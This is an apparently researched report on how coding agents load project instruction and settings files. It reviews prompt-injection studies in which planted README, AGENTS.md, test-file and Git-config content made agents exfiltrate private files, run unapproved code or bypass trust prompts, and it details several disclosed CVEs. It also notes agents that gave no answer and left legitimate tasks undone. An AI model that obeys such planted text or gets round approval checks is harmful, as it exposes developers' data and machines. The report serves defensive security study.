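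The Prompt Shelf's *Does Claude Code Support AGENTS.md?* (2026) reports that Claude Code did not support AGENTS.md in May 2026. Claude Code has since added support, and in interactive sessions it prints a line naming the AGENTS.md it has loaded. Users and administrators can change which instruction files load, but Claude Code ignores any attempt to change this in the project's own settings, just as Git ignores a repository's attempt to list itself as trusted.

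Users of most other harnesses have to find out for themselves what the harness loaded. Li and colleagues propose that vendors publish a manifest listing every context source with its role and scope.

### What the AGENTS.md format settles

A shared format could in principle make agents treat files consistently. OpenAI released one, AGENTS.md, in August 2025, and Cursor, Google and other toolmakers helped shape it. In December 2025, OpenAI donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to KernelTalks' *AGENTS.md Just Turned One. The Evidence on Whether It Works Is Mixed*. When AGENTS.md files conflict, the one nearest to the file being edited takes precedence over those further up the folder tree. According to Mintlify's copy of the project's documentation, "User chat prompts always override instructions in AGENTS.md."

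The foundation can't enforce either rule, because AGENTS.md is a convention and each vendor writes its own code to find and load the files. The rule about chat prompts conflicts with the ranking in OpenCode and the other harnesses that put project files in the system role. Their vendors may add wording that tells the model to follow the user's prompt over the files, but the system role still ranks the files higher.

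Vendors also interpret "nearest wins" differently. Codex keeps all the files and puts the nearest one last, on the theory that later text overrides earlier text. An unsigned online guide titled AGENTS.md describes GitHub Copilot as using only the nearest file. If so, a short AGENTS.md in a subfolder cancels every rule in the main one, including rules its authors never meant to change. Claude Code joins its CLAUDE.md files in a similar order to Codex, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the later one prevails. McMillan's test with contradictory files gives some reason to doubt that order has much effect on which instruction an agent follows.

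The format's rules also don't cover projects with instruction files for several tools. Augment Code, which sells a coding agent, describes precedence between tools as underspecified and warns that agents in one repository can end up following different rules without anyone noticing. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025), that agent reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and two formats of its own, so a maintainer who wrote CLAUDE.md only for Claude Code was also instructing Copilot. KernelTalks reports that Gemini CLI and the open-source agent Aider, by contrast, load AGENTS.md only if someone configures them to.

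A deeper problem is that the nearest-file rule ranks instructions by location. Within one company, location is a good guide to expertise because the payments team, for example, knows best how to test the payments code. But when a project includes other people's code, the nearest file may have been written by the people the maintainers know least.

### What administrators and users can change

Employers can add their own instructions. Anthropic lets an organisation install a CLAUDE.md in a protected folder on every employee's machine. Employees can exclude other CLAUDE.md files individually, but not this one. But the managed file loads before personal and project files, and the model may not follow it. An employee who turns off CLAUDE.md loading for a session also turns off the managed file. Anthropic therefore advises administrators to use the file for guidance and to enforce firm rules through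 managed settings, which the harness applies regardless of the model's output.

Codex has a separate set of administrator requirements for this purpose. *The Codex CLI Instruction Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) describes them as pure constraints, with no guidance about the project. If several sets exist, those the company manages through the cloud take precedence, followed by those from its device-management software and then those in a system file on the machine.

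An administrator can also decide that project files shouldn't count as instructions. One Claude Code setting loads only the organisation's managed instructions, so a company could let employees examine unfamiliar repositories without loading the agent instructions inside them. The model could still open AGENTS.md as an ordinary document, but it would then receive the text as a tool result.

Users have more control than most probably realise. A developer chooses the agent and the folder it starts in, and both affect which files load. She can write a personal instruction file that applies to all her projects, or exclude particular project files. In Claude Code, she can add text to the system prompt when launching a session, which gives that text a higher role than the project's CLAUDE.md.

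She can also give authority to files that weren't written for agents. Codex lets users list extra filenames to treat as instruction files, and *AGENTS.md Advanced Patterns* (Vaughan, 2026) uses CONTRIBUTING.md as its example. This suits a team that has a good contributor guide and doesn't want to maintain a second one. But the setting is in her personal configuration, so it applies to every repository she opens. Whenever Codex starts in a project whose top folder has no AGENTS.md, it will load that project's contribution guide as instructions. In terms of Day and colleagues' formula, R × C, she has raised R to 1 for all of these guides, even though strangers may have written them.

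### What the model judges for itself

Harnesses leave some loading decisions to the model. Many support skills, which are short instruction files for particular tasks. The harness first loads only each skill's name and description, and the model decides whether the rest is relevant. Even the description can have authority, since seven of the 12 harnesses put it in the system role. Cursor's rule files have a similar option, which a guide on HackerNoon lists as "Agent Requested". Some maintainers use CLAUDE.md to ask the agent in plain words to read AGENTS.md, instead of using the import syntax. Anthropic warns that the model then sees AGENTS.md only if it decides to open it.

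Once the model has the text, it must decide what to do with it. For instructions in tool results, OpenAI's Model Spec describes four responses:

- ignore an instruction that is clearly unrelated to the task
- follow one that is clearly intended and low-risk
- ask the user about one that might be intended but could have serious side effects
- otherwise make a best guess and tell the user about the uncertainty

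Applied to the date library, these work well in clear cases. A line in the README naming the test command is relevant and fairly harmless, so the agent follows it. A request for the developer's private files has nothing to do with fixing a date bug, so the agent should ignore it. A setup step that downloads and runs a script from an unfamiliar website is harder to judge because it could be a normal part of installation or an attack, and the Spec would have the agent ask. Someone planting an instruction will try to make it look relevant and low-risk so that the agent doesn't ask.

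OpenAI also tells models to consider where the text came from and how much the user is likely to know about it. For example, an AGENTS.md "checked into the current directory" probably deserves more trust than stuff.txt in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. This is sensible in a project that the developer works on every day, but a stranger's AGENTS.md fits the same description as soon as she clones the stranger's project and starts the agent there. To distinguish the two cases, the model would need information about who wrote the file and whether the user has any relationship with them, which is missing if the harness supplies only the text and a folder path.

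The Spec discusses AGENTS files as tool results, whose instructions the model should weigh one by one, but Codex delivers AGENTS.md in a user message, where plain text has the user's authority by default. OpenAI's definition of the user role also includes "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", and the Spec tells models to watch for untrusted text that someone has put in a user message without marking it. A careful model could therefore still treat the file with some suspicion, but it would have to go against the role that OpenAI's own harness had assigned to the file.

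### What is left to the maintainers

Maintainers decide what an agent obeys in the sense that they control the wording of the project's instruction file. They can add or delete rules and refuse pull requests that change them. If an agent loads the file and nothing conflicts with it, the file may be the agent's only guidance on how to build and test the project. Maintainers have the most control when they run an agent on their own servers, because they also choose the harness, its version and its settings. Even there, Li and colleagues' override file replaced the maintainers' instructions before anyone had accepted the new file.

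Maintainers control much less on a contributor's machine. They can't set the role in which their file arrives, prevent another file from suppressing it, or know which other instructions the contributor's employer has added. Most don't write with particular agents in mind either, and only 8.6% of the projects in Zarzycki's census name a specific agent anywhere in their instructions. An instruction such as "Never edit the generated files" may outrank the contributor's request in Cline, rank equally with it in Codex, and not reach Aider at all.

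Some maintainers contribute to the inconsistency by putting separate content in AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki found this in 598 of the 2,388 projects that have both files. In those projects, Claude Code reads only CLAUDE.md by default, while Codex reads only AGENTS.md unless the user has added other filenames. A security rule in only one file therefore applies to some contributors' agents and not others. Maintainers can avoid this by having CLAUDE.md import AGENTS.md.

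Users can check which instructions an agent has received. In Claude Code, the `/context all` command lists the instruction files loaded at launch, and OpenAI suggests asking Codex to list its active instruction sources. The results can differ for another agent, version or starting folder.

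## How often do agents obey instructions planted in documentation?

In controlled tests, the share of runs in which agents carried out planted instructions has ranged from zero to more than 80%. Researchers call this share the attack success rate. It depends on the model, the harness, the agent's task, the file that held the instruction and what the researchers counted as success.

One of the highest figures, 85%, comes from a study of READMEs that Kao and colleagues published in March 2026. They took 500 READMEs from GitHub projects in five programming languages and added an instruction to the setup or requirements section of each, telling the agent to send a private file to someone else. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 in Anthropic's computer-use agent, which can operate a desktop as well as run commands. An attack counted as successful only if data from the right file reached an outside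 server that the researchers controlled.

Kao and colleagues varied the instruction's wording, its level of abstraction and its distance from the README. Direct orders worked best. The agent was more likely to refuse or skip a suggestion, apparently because the step looked optional, so whether a step looked required seems to have mattered more than whether it looked safe. Success remained high when the instruction was in a document one or two links from the README, and fell with longer chains of links.

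The instructions ranged in abstraction from an exact shell command, to using an application such as cloud storage, to a social request such as emailing the file to a colleague. Across all link depths, the agent copied the file to another machine by command in 34 of 42 runs but emailed it in 8 of 42. Kao and colleagues suggest that models have learned to be careful with email but not with equally harmful file transfers. These results come from only seven runs per combination. For any one goal, the agent obeyed in at most one more run when the instruction was hidden one link away than when it was in the README itself.

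They also tried four other models in a simulation, where an attack succeeded if the model called a function that would have leaked private data. The success rates were between 46% and 79%, which aren't comparable with the 85% because no file had to leave a real machine. An attack can fail at that step. OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent, found the right file and issued the command to send it, and the leak failed only because its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

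### Why setup guides are hard cases

Installing a program usually means following the README's commands, so a model can't treat an instruction to run something as a warning sign. Legitimate projects ask people to download files, put passwords in configuration files and run scripts that use the network, so an attack can look just like a normal step. None of the 15 people who reviewed some of these READMEs for clarity identified the planted instruction either.

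An agent could have caught the attack that Kao and colleagues tested, because installing a library doesn't require sending a private file to a stranger. The agent could have refused that step and finished the rest. Sonnet 3.7 usually sent the file anyway, though better training might correct this. A planted line that adds one more package to the installation is harder to catch, because the agent would have to determine whether the project needs that package.

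### Reaching the file and complying with it

In their August 2026 workspace study, Day and colleagues asked an agent to explain what a codebase does and how it is organised. The agent ran a planted script in about a third of sessions, although running commands was not part of the task. The instruction to run the script was at the top of the main README. The agent was OpenCode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and it could run commands without asking for approval. The script was harmless and printed two markers so the researchers could confirm that it had run.

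Day and colleagues used 100 repositories in ten programming languages and scored each for modularity, roughly the number of interacting parts. In the least modular projects, the agent opened the README in 92.1% of sessions and complied with the planted instructions in 47.6% of those. Multiplying these rates gives compliance in 43.8% of all sessions, a negligible difference from the reported 44.0%.

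| Modularity score | Sessions | Opened the README (R) | Complied after opening it (C) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 373 | 92.1% | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| 3–4 | 450 | 90.1% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| 5–7 | 438 | 86.0% | 30.6% | 26.5% |

The attack worked less often in more modular projects mainly because agents that read the instruction were less likely to act on it. If only C had changed between the top and bottom rows, the success rate would have fallen to 0.921 × 0.306 = 28.2%, compared with 0.860 × 0.476 = 40.9% if only R had changed.

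Day and colleagues recommend modular code as a low-effort protection, on the theory that agents treat text inside one of many small modules as code. This experiment can't support that explanation, because the instruction was in the README, not in a module. The projects also differed in other ways, including language, and success ranged from 22% in Java projects to 50% in Ruby projects. Reorganising a codebase on this evidence would be premature.

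For source files, whether the agent opens the file matters more. In a subset of ten repositories, Day and colleagues put the instruction in a comment on the first line of a source file. The agent obeyed it in 38% of sessions when the file was two folder levels down, 24% at three levels and 8.5% at four, mainly because it opened fewer of the deeper files.

Compliance also fell as the instruction moved down the README, from 8% at the top to 4% in the middle and 2% at the end, perhaps because the model had already interpreted the file as a description by the time it reached the instruction. Formatting the instruction to resemble a system message reversed the pattern, with compliance at 6% at the top and 20% at the end. The harness still delivered the text as an ordinary file, so its greater influence at the end came from its appearance alone.

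The low numbers in this position test are puzzling. With R at 75% to 86%, compliance of 8% means a success rate of 6% or 7%. In another test with the same ten repositories, model and harness, a README instruction succeeded in 25.7% of sessions. The unknown cause of that gap had a larger effect than most of the variables tested in the study.

### Files that load automatically

Agents open some documents far less often than the main README. Dhuri cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which agents without a reminder opened a project's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs. Even if the model always obeyed an instruction planted in that file, the instruction could succeed in at most 3.5% of those runs.

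When AGENTS.md is loaded automatically, the success rate equals C. Day and colleagues call AGENTS.md the most effective of the places they tested, but they give no rate for it. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for instruction files. Its benchmark, RedClaw-Bench, contains 330 AI-generated cases and tests two stages of an attack separately. In the first, the agent's files are clean, and a web page, email or document contains text meant to make the agent add a malicious rule to its instruction file or install a malicious skill. In the second, the rule or skill is already there, and the test is whether the agent carries out the harmful action during an ordinary task. A smaller set of cases covers attacks that begin and end within one session. Each figure below comes from 30 cases.

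| What the agent did | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Added a malicious rule to its instruction file | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| Installed a malicious skill | 53.3% | 10.0% |
| Acted on a rule already in its instruction file | 63.3% | 13.3% |
| Acted on a skill already installed | 66.7% | 30.0% |
| Obeyed outside text within a single session | 23.3% | 16.7% |

Averaged over instruction files and skills, attacks succeeded against Codex 65.0% of the time at both stages, and against Claude Code 26.7% of the time at the first and 21.7% at the second. An outsider who controls only a web page must succeed at both stages. If the stages were independent, an attack through the instruction file would succeed against Codex in about 0.767 × 0.633 = 49% of attempts, and against Claude Code in 0.433 × 0.133 = 6%. These estimates are rough because the two stages use different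 cases. Both agents wrote malicious rules into their instruction files more often than they obeyed outside text directly, probably because adding a line to a notes file looks less dangerous than the action it later causes.

These rates overstate how often a typical planted instruction would work. Li, Hu and colleagues kept a case only if the attack succeeded against another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in a trial run. Only 20.1% of the generated first-stage cases and 46.1% of the second-stage ones qualified. This filter is sensible for a test meant to separate strong agents from weak ones, but it removes most of the attacks that failed. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, attacks on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 succeeded no more than 1% of the time.

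Even a file that always loads can have little effect. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) describes malicious CLAUDE.md files that told agents to leave security checks out of the code they wrote. Some described this as good engineering practice, and others gave the instruction without justification. On 36 programming tasks, the files changed the share of secure solutions by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern across Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two other models. Eight points is about three tasks out of 36, so the test could have missed a modest effect, but it found nothing close to the rates in RedClaw-Bench.

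Agents seem much more likely to comply when a file is wrong but not malicious. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices. An outdated instruction looks no more harmful than a current one, so a model's caution about attacks gives little protection against it.

### Planted code in configuration and test files

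In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues planted code instead of prose in a build configuration file or a test file in 20 real repositories. They then asked an agent to install the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. An attack succeeded if data from the test machine reached a server that stood in for the attacker's. The main experiment was 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4.

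The attack's success rate depended heavily on the agent's task. It succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the agent was running tests, 24.9% when it was installing the project, 14.8% when it was adding a feature and 8.6% when it was fixing a bug. Codex warned the user about the planted code in 34.9% of installation runs but only 9.4% of test runs. Zhu and colleagues think the agent inspects configuration files but treats test files as something to run. In one project, the agent noticed a suspicious entry in the configuration during installation but executed the planted test code without comment when asked to run the tests.

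The developer's phrasing had a smaller effect. Very terse requests lowered the odds of a successful attack by 29% compared with ordinary ones, but terseness is probably not a useful defense. In an example Zhu and colleagues examined closely, the agent made 52 tool calls after a normal request. After a terse one, it made only 37 and stopped before reaching the tests that contained the planted code.

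The formula R × C underestimates the attack's success rate here. In the installation runs where Codex had no additional skills or rules, it opened the planted file 86.4% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 26.4% of the runs where it opened the file. Multiplying these rates gives 22.8%, but the attack succeeded in 29.6% of all the runs. The other 6.8 points, almost a quarter of the successful attacks, came from runs in which the agent never opened the file. Presumably the installation software ran the planted code itself, so the model didn't obey any planted instructions in those runs.

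### Why the rates differ so much

The main results by file type are:

| Planted in | Agent and model | Agent's task | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| README | Claude computer use, Sonnet 3.7 | install software | up to 85% | Kao and colleagues |
| README | OpenCode, gpt-oss-120b | explain the codebase | 26.5% to 44.0% | Day and colleagues |
| Source file, two levels down | OpenCode, gpt-oss-120b | explain the codebase | 38% | Day and colleagues |
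| Source file, four levels down | OpenCode, gpt-oss-120b | explain the codebase | 8.5% | Day and colleagues |
| AGENTS.md | Codex, GPT-5.4 | varied everyday tasks | 63.3% | Li, Hu and colleagues |
| CLAUDE.md | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | varied everyday tasks | 13.3% | Li, Hu and colleagues |
| Build configuration file | Codex, GPT-5.4 | install the project | 24.9% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Test file | Codex, GPT-5.4 | run the tests | 45.5% | Zhu and colleagues |

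Several things change from one row to the next, so the table doesn't rank files by how dangerous they are. Kao and colleagues' attack had to get private data out of the machine, while Day and colleagues' attack only had to run a script that printed some text. A model may well be more likely to go along with the second attack, but the first has the higher rate, probably because its agent was following setup instructions and used an older model.

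The harness can matter as much as the model, so a model's attack success rate is incomplete without the name of the harness. In RedClaw-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 acted on poisoned instruction files in 13.3% of cases in Claude Code and 86.7% in OpenClaw. When Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 without additional skills or rules, it triggered the planted test code in 44.7% of runs in Codex and 13.1% in OpenCode.

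Part of the difference may be that some agents get less done. Claude Code completed the user's legitimate task in 36.7% of those RedClaw-Bench cases, and OpenClaw in 83.3%. Zhu and colleagues also found Claude Code the most resistant agent overall, but in their records it completed none of its tasks in 610 runs without skills or rules. That suggests a fault in the setup or scoring, so their comparison of agents is less reliable than their comparison of tasks.

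The chance that an attack succeeds also depends on the number of attempts. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 20 attempts. The slower rise suggests that the model consistently resists some attacks but is vulnerable to others, so neither rate can be calculated from the other.

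The rates from these tests don't measure how likely a developer is to suffer an attack, because every test begins with the malicious text already in place. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched two million popular READMEs for hidden text aimed at AI systems and found attacks in only four. Day and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues also let their agents run commands without approval. A developer who reads each command before allowing it would presumably stop some of these attacks.

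### What newer models do

Vendors have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. Kao and colleagues' Sonnet 3.7 is several generations old. RedClaw-Bench and Zhu and colleagues both used GPT-5.4, which has been followed by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. But an upgrade doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Zhu and colleagues switched Codex from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the success rate in runs without skills or rules barely changed, from 22.6% to 23.0%.

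Anthropic's own tests give much lower figures for coding. According to Digital Applied (2026), attackers who adapted their attempts succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 2.09% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. Despite this fivefold difference, Anthropic describes the two models as broadly comparable in their vulnerability to malicious attacks across the settings where they act as agents. Both rates are higher than the zero that VentureBeat reports for the older Opus 4.6. The tests may have become harder since then, in which case the figures would not reliably show progress from one model to the next.

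Even these models now have successors. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 followed in September, according to its own *System Card* (2026).

The most recent experiment, by Nakibly and Babo in November 2026, tested three Claude 5.5 models and two versions of GPT-5.6 on 43 real attacks that people had posted on GitHub. Most of the attacks were in issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone can submit, so this was not a test of READMEs. Four of the models never carried out an attack. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out 8 of the 43 in whole or in part. Companies are likely to choose a model like this to process every new issue because it is cheap.

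Each model gave only one response to each attack, and the tools were simulated, so multi-step attacks had little chance to develop. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which blocked the attack but also left the legitimate task undone. In 6 runs, it still gave no answer after Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden text.

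## How do editor and tool settings come to run commands?

In almost a quarter of the successful attacks in Zhu and colleagues' installation tests, the agent never opened the planted file. The installation software presumably ran the code. Commands in settings files can also run without the agent reading them, because an editor, a harness or a tool such as Git runs them when certain events occur.

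Many common programs have settings that can run commands. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* lists VS Code, Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler, all of which the Miasma worm used in 2026. Some of the commands run when a developer installs packages or runs tests. Others run when she opens a folder or starts an agent, usually after a single trust prompt.

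### What the settings are for

Editor tasks, like those in the date library's `.vscode/tasks.json`, save developers from retyping build and test commands. A developer normally starts a task herself, unless its author has set it to run when the folder opens.

A hook is a command that the harness runs when a given event occurs, such as the start of a session or an edit to a file. Teams use hooks to format code after every edit or to block changes to production files. They can also put these requests in an instruction file, but Voria and colleagues found that agents complied with such instructions in only about 60% of relevant commits. The harness runs a hook every time its event occurs, regardless of who wrote the hook.

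Tool-server definitions connect an agent to databases, issue trackers and other outside tools, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A local tool server is a program on the developer's machine, so its definition includes the command that starts it. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex runs this command as soon as a developer opens a trusted project, even if the agent never uses the tool.

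Permission lists name commands that the agent may run without asking, so that the developer doesn't have to approve the same test command repeatedly. The lists don't start these commands; the model still has to propose them. Entries can be broader than they look. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program.

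Even a setting for a minor convenience can run a command. AVID (2026), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a Codex setting that specifies a program to notify the user when the agent finishes a turn. A project's own settings file could specify that program, so a stranger's program would run at the end of the first turn.

### Three flaws in Claude Code's project settings

Claude Code reads shared settings from `.claude/settings.json`, a file in the repository. This lets a team keep the same hooks and tools on every machine, but anyone who can change the repository can change the file too. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), by two researchers at the security company Check Point, examines what a hostile version could do. The researchers reported three flaws to Anthropic in 2025 and published them in February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed them.

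The first involved hooks. Donenfeld and Vanunu added a harmless hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. They read in Claude Code's trust prompt that the tool might execute files "with your permission", so they expected a second question before the hook ran, but the calculator opened as soon as they accepted. Anthropic responded in August 2025 by making the warning clearer (advisory GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6). The hooks still run once a developer accepts it. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic regards trusting a folder as consent to its entire configuration.

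The second flaw, listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2025-59536, bypassed the prompt. Claude Code was supposed to ask before starting a project's tool servers, but two settings could approve them in advance, and the project could supply those settings. With either setting on, the command that starts a server ran before the user could read the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed this in September 2025, and according to its current documentation, a project's tool servers have their own approval prompt.

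The third, CVE-2026-21852, let an attacker steal a user's API key without running a command. A project could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests to the model, and Claude Code sent some of these before the user had answered the trust prompt. The requests include the API key, a secret that identifies the account to be billed. Anyone who stole the key could run up charges and, where a team shared a workspace on Anthropic's servers, read and change the files its members had stored there. Since December 2025, Claude Code has sent no such requests until the user accepts the prompt.

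Codex had a similar problem. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) records that versions up to 0.23.0 loaded a project's settings without confirmation, so commands in the settings' tool-server definitions ran when the developer started Codex in that project.

### How a Git performance setting ran programs

In large projects, Git can take a long time to work out which files have changed. The `core.fsmonitor` setting speeds this up by naming a helper program that tracks changes. Git reads the setting from the repository's own `.git/config` and runs the helper during routine commands such as `git status` and `git diff`.

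Many agents run these commands at startup to tell the model which branch it is on and which files have changed. On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security disclosed that this could start an attacker's program. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight such flaws in seven agents. A harness's approval rules cover commands that the model proposes, but here the harness itself ran Git, and Git started the program. The program therefore ran outside the agent's sandbox, with all the developer's privileges and without an approval prompt.

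| Agent | When the program ran | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | before the user accepted the trust prompt | fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, `ultrareview` command | before the user accepted the trust prompt | open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex CLI | while Codex collected information about the repository | fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | when the user opened the folder | fixed |
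| goose | during `goose review`, before any contact with the model | fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Hermes Agent | before the user accepted the trust prompt | open in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | before the user logged in | open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | at the first keystroke | open in 1.0.13 |

The attack works only if `.git/config` arrives with the repository. An ordinary clone doesn't copy it, because Git transfers only commits and the files recorded in them, and this file isn't part of any commit. Zipping or syncing the project folder copies everything in it, including the hidden `.git` folder. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) points out that web agencies routinely take over old client sites as folders, because the client never had a repository address to give them.

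Cloning doesn't fully protect against related flaws. A second repository buried inside a clone is still a risk, and Digital Matters mentions another Claude Code flaw, fixed in version 2.1.163, that worked through a clone.

OpenAI published three advisories on the day of Manifold's disclosure, crediting three other research groups. Debian's *CVE-2026-19592* reproduces the one on `core.fsmonitor`, in which OpenAI confirms that the program could read, change or delete the user's files. CVE-2026-19590 concerns the setting for the location of Git's own hooks. CVE-2026-19593 involves filters that Git applies to files and affected the desktop version of Codex. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) shows that OpenAI had known about this last flaw since 2 June. The Hacker News lists fixed versions of both Codex Desktop and the command-line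 program.

The published severity scores are a poor guide to the risk. On a scale of 0 to 10, OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026) gives the goose flaw 7.0, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) gives the Codex filter flaw 9.8. A score that high normally means the victim doesn't have to do anything, but here the user has to obtain a prepared folder and open it in Codex.

### An old flaw with more triggers

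Justin Steven described the danger of `core.fsmonitor` in *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor* (2022), four years before Manifold did. At first, he considered such settings features of Git and blamed any tool that ran Git automatically in an untrusted repository. He had the strong sense that Git's security team agreed. OSV's *CVE-2024-32465* (2024), a record of another Git flaw, advises against using Git in repositories from untrusted archives.

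Code editors had already faced this problem. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* says that `git status` had let attackers bypass the trust prompt in older versions of VS Code and the JetBrains editors. VS Code fixed this in 2021 by running no Git commands until the user had trusted the folder. Anthropic made a similar change in November 2025, when Claude Code 2.0.34 stopped running `git status` before the prompt. But Manifold found the same startup behaviour again in version 2.1.193, from June 2026.

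The later fix turns off dangerous settings each time Claude Code calls Git. paddo (2026) argues in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* that this is fragile, because every new feature that calls Git has to do the same and Git has many settings that can name a program. The `ultrareview` flaw supports that argument, since it used a setting that this command did not turn off. But turning a setting off still protects a developer who clicks "yes" out of habit, which waiting for trust does not, so the two measures work well together.

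A Git safeguard from 2022 doesn't help with copied folders, because it only blocks buried repositories. *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, by grith, a company that sells protection for agents, reports a test in which the planted program still ran with the safeguard on. Turning off `core.fsmonitor` for the command stopped the program from running. grith also found that Claude Code 2.1.263 and later turn this setting off, and inferred that Anthropic had fixed the `ultrareview` flaw by then. That doesn't follow, because the flaw used a different setting, which Manifold has not named.

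Agents have created more occasions for such settings to run commands. Editor settings take effect when the editor opens the folder or a developer runs a task, but an agent's harness may run commands when a session starts, when the model edits a file and when a turn ends. People also use agents to inspect unfamiliar folders, so a cautious developer who asks an agent to check a colleague's archive before she opens it in her editor could trigger an attack.

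Each of these events gets less human attention. The developer doesn't type the background Git commands and normally never sees them. Anthropic describes its trust prompt as a feature of interactive sessions, and Adversa AI built a version of its attack on Claude Code that needed no click when the agent ran on an automated build server. SafeDep says that reviewers rarely examine settings files as closely as code, and so do Donenfeld and Vanunu. Neither source measured this, but it fits how most people think of settings files.

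### Agents that edit their own settings

Settings files are usually plain text inside the project, where the agent has permission to edit files. A planted line in the README could therefore get the agent to add an editor task, a hook, a tool server or a broader permission for itself. The harness would later act on the new entry.

As with instruction files, an attacker may find it easier to get a settings file edited than to get the harmful action carried out directly. Li and colleagues list agents' configuration files among the places where an attacker's text can spread, and control of the developer's machine among the consequences.

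A permission list is also the closest thing a harness has to a written record of what the developer has authorized. If the agent adds an entry because of instructions in a README, the entry will look like the developer's own decision, and nobody checking the list later could tell otherwise from the entry alone.

Products guard against agents editing settings that can run commands, but they do so at different points. Cursor's sandbox on macOS blocked the agent from writing to `.git/config`. Pillar Security got around the block because Git can keep the same information under another folder name, and Cursor's own Git features then acted on it outside the sandbox. Codex asks the user to review hooks before it runs them, which should also catch a hook that the agent added. Claude Code doesn't have the same review for hooks, according to Datadog, although it does ask about a project's tool servers.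 The Codex and Claude Code checks come when the setting is about to take effect. There seems to be no product-by-product comparison of which agents ask before editing such settings, and the answer probably depends on how much the user has already allowed.

### What a scan of public repositories found

In September 2026, Kapner and colleagues at the software company Red Hat scanned 3,171 public GitHub repositories for risky or faulty agent settings. Their software looked for six conditions. They classed 2,660 of the repositories as "setups", which combine at least two kinds of component, such as hooks and tool servers, and the other 511 as collections of skills.

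| Condition | Setups | Skill collections |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | 0 |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 (2.5%) | 0 |
| Skill that approves broad tool use in advance | 101 (3.8%) | 19 (3.7%) |
| Subagent (a helper agent) with no description | 22 (0.8%) | 0 |
| Skill with no header | 60 (2.3%) | 18 (3.5%) |
| Skill header with no description | 4 (0.2%) | 0 |

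The first three are security exposures, and 409 setups (15.4%) had at least one of them. The others are formatting errors. Skill collections have zeros for tool servers and permissions because a repository with either component didn't count as a collection, so the zeros aren't evidence of how careful their creators are.

The most common exposure was a tool server with no fixed version, which appeared in 24.5% of the setups that configured any tool servers. The settings file names the package but leaves the installer to choose the version, so the program can change while the file stays the same. A maintainer who approves the file is in effect also approving the package's future releases.

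These percentages don't describe GitHub as a whole. Kapner and colleagues found their candidates through agent-related topics, README references, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, all of which favour projects that advertise their agent tools. They then excluded 1,633 repositories that had only instruction files and 3,065 that had no agent components.

A finding also proves only that a file contains a certain entry. It doesn't show that any agent loads the file, that the user's or employer's own rules leave the permission in force, or that anyone has exploited it. The maintainers may have granted a broad permission deliberately, for example because the machine holds nothing valuable. A clean result doesn't show that a project is safe, either. Kapner and colleagues didn't measure how many problems their scanner missed, and a malicious tool server with a fixed version number would meet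 none of the six conditions.

Even the meaning of an entry can be hard to establish. The scanner at first flagged permissions for `find`, a program that searches for files, because `find` can also run other commands. A second program, written to check the scanner, made the same assumption. But Claude Code's documentation says that a general permission for `find` doesn't cover the options that run commands or delete files, so Kapner and colleagues had to withdraw 62 findings. The same entry could be dangerous in an agent that interprets it differently.

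## Have attackers used these files in practice?

Yes, but few published cases include confirmed damage, and in none of those is it clear that a model caused the damage by obeying a project file. In 2026, attackers rewrote a CLAUDE.md through a pull request, used stolen accounts to plant settings files, published malicious projects with persuasive READMEs, and got an AGENTS.md into a user's Downloads folder. Claude refused to follow the rewritten CLAUDE.md, and most of the planted settings didn't need a model to take effect.

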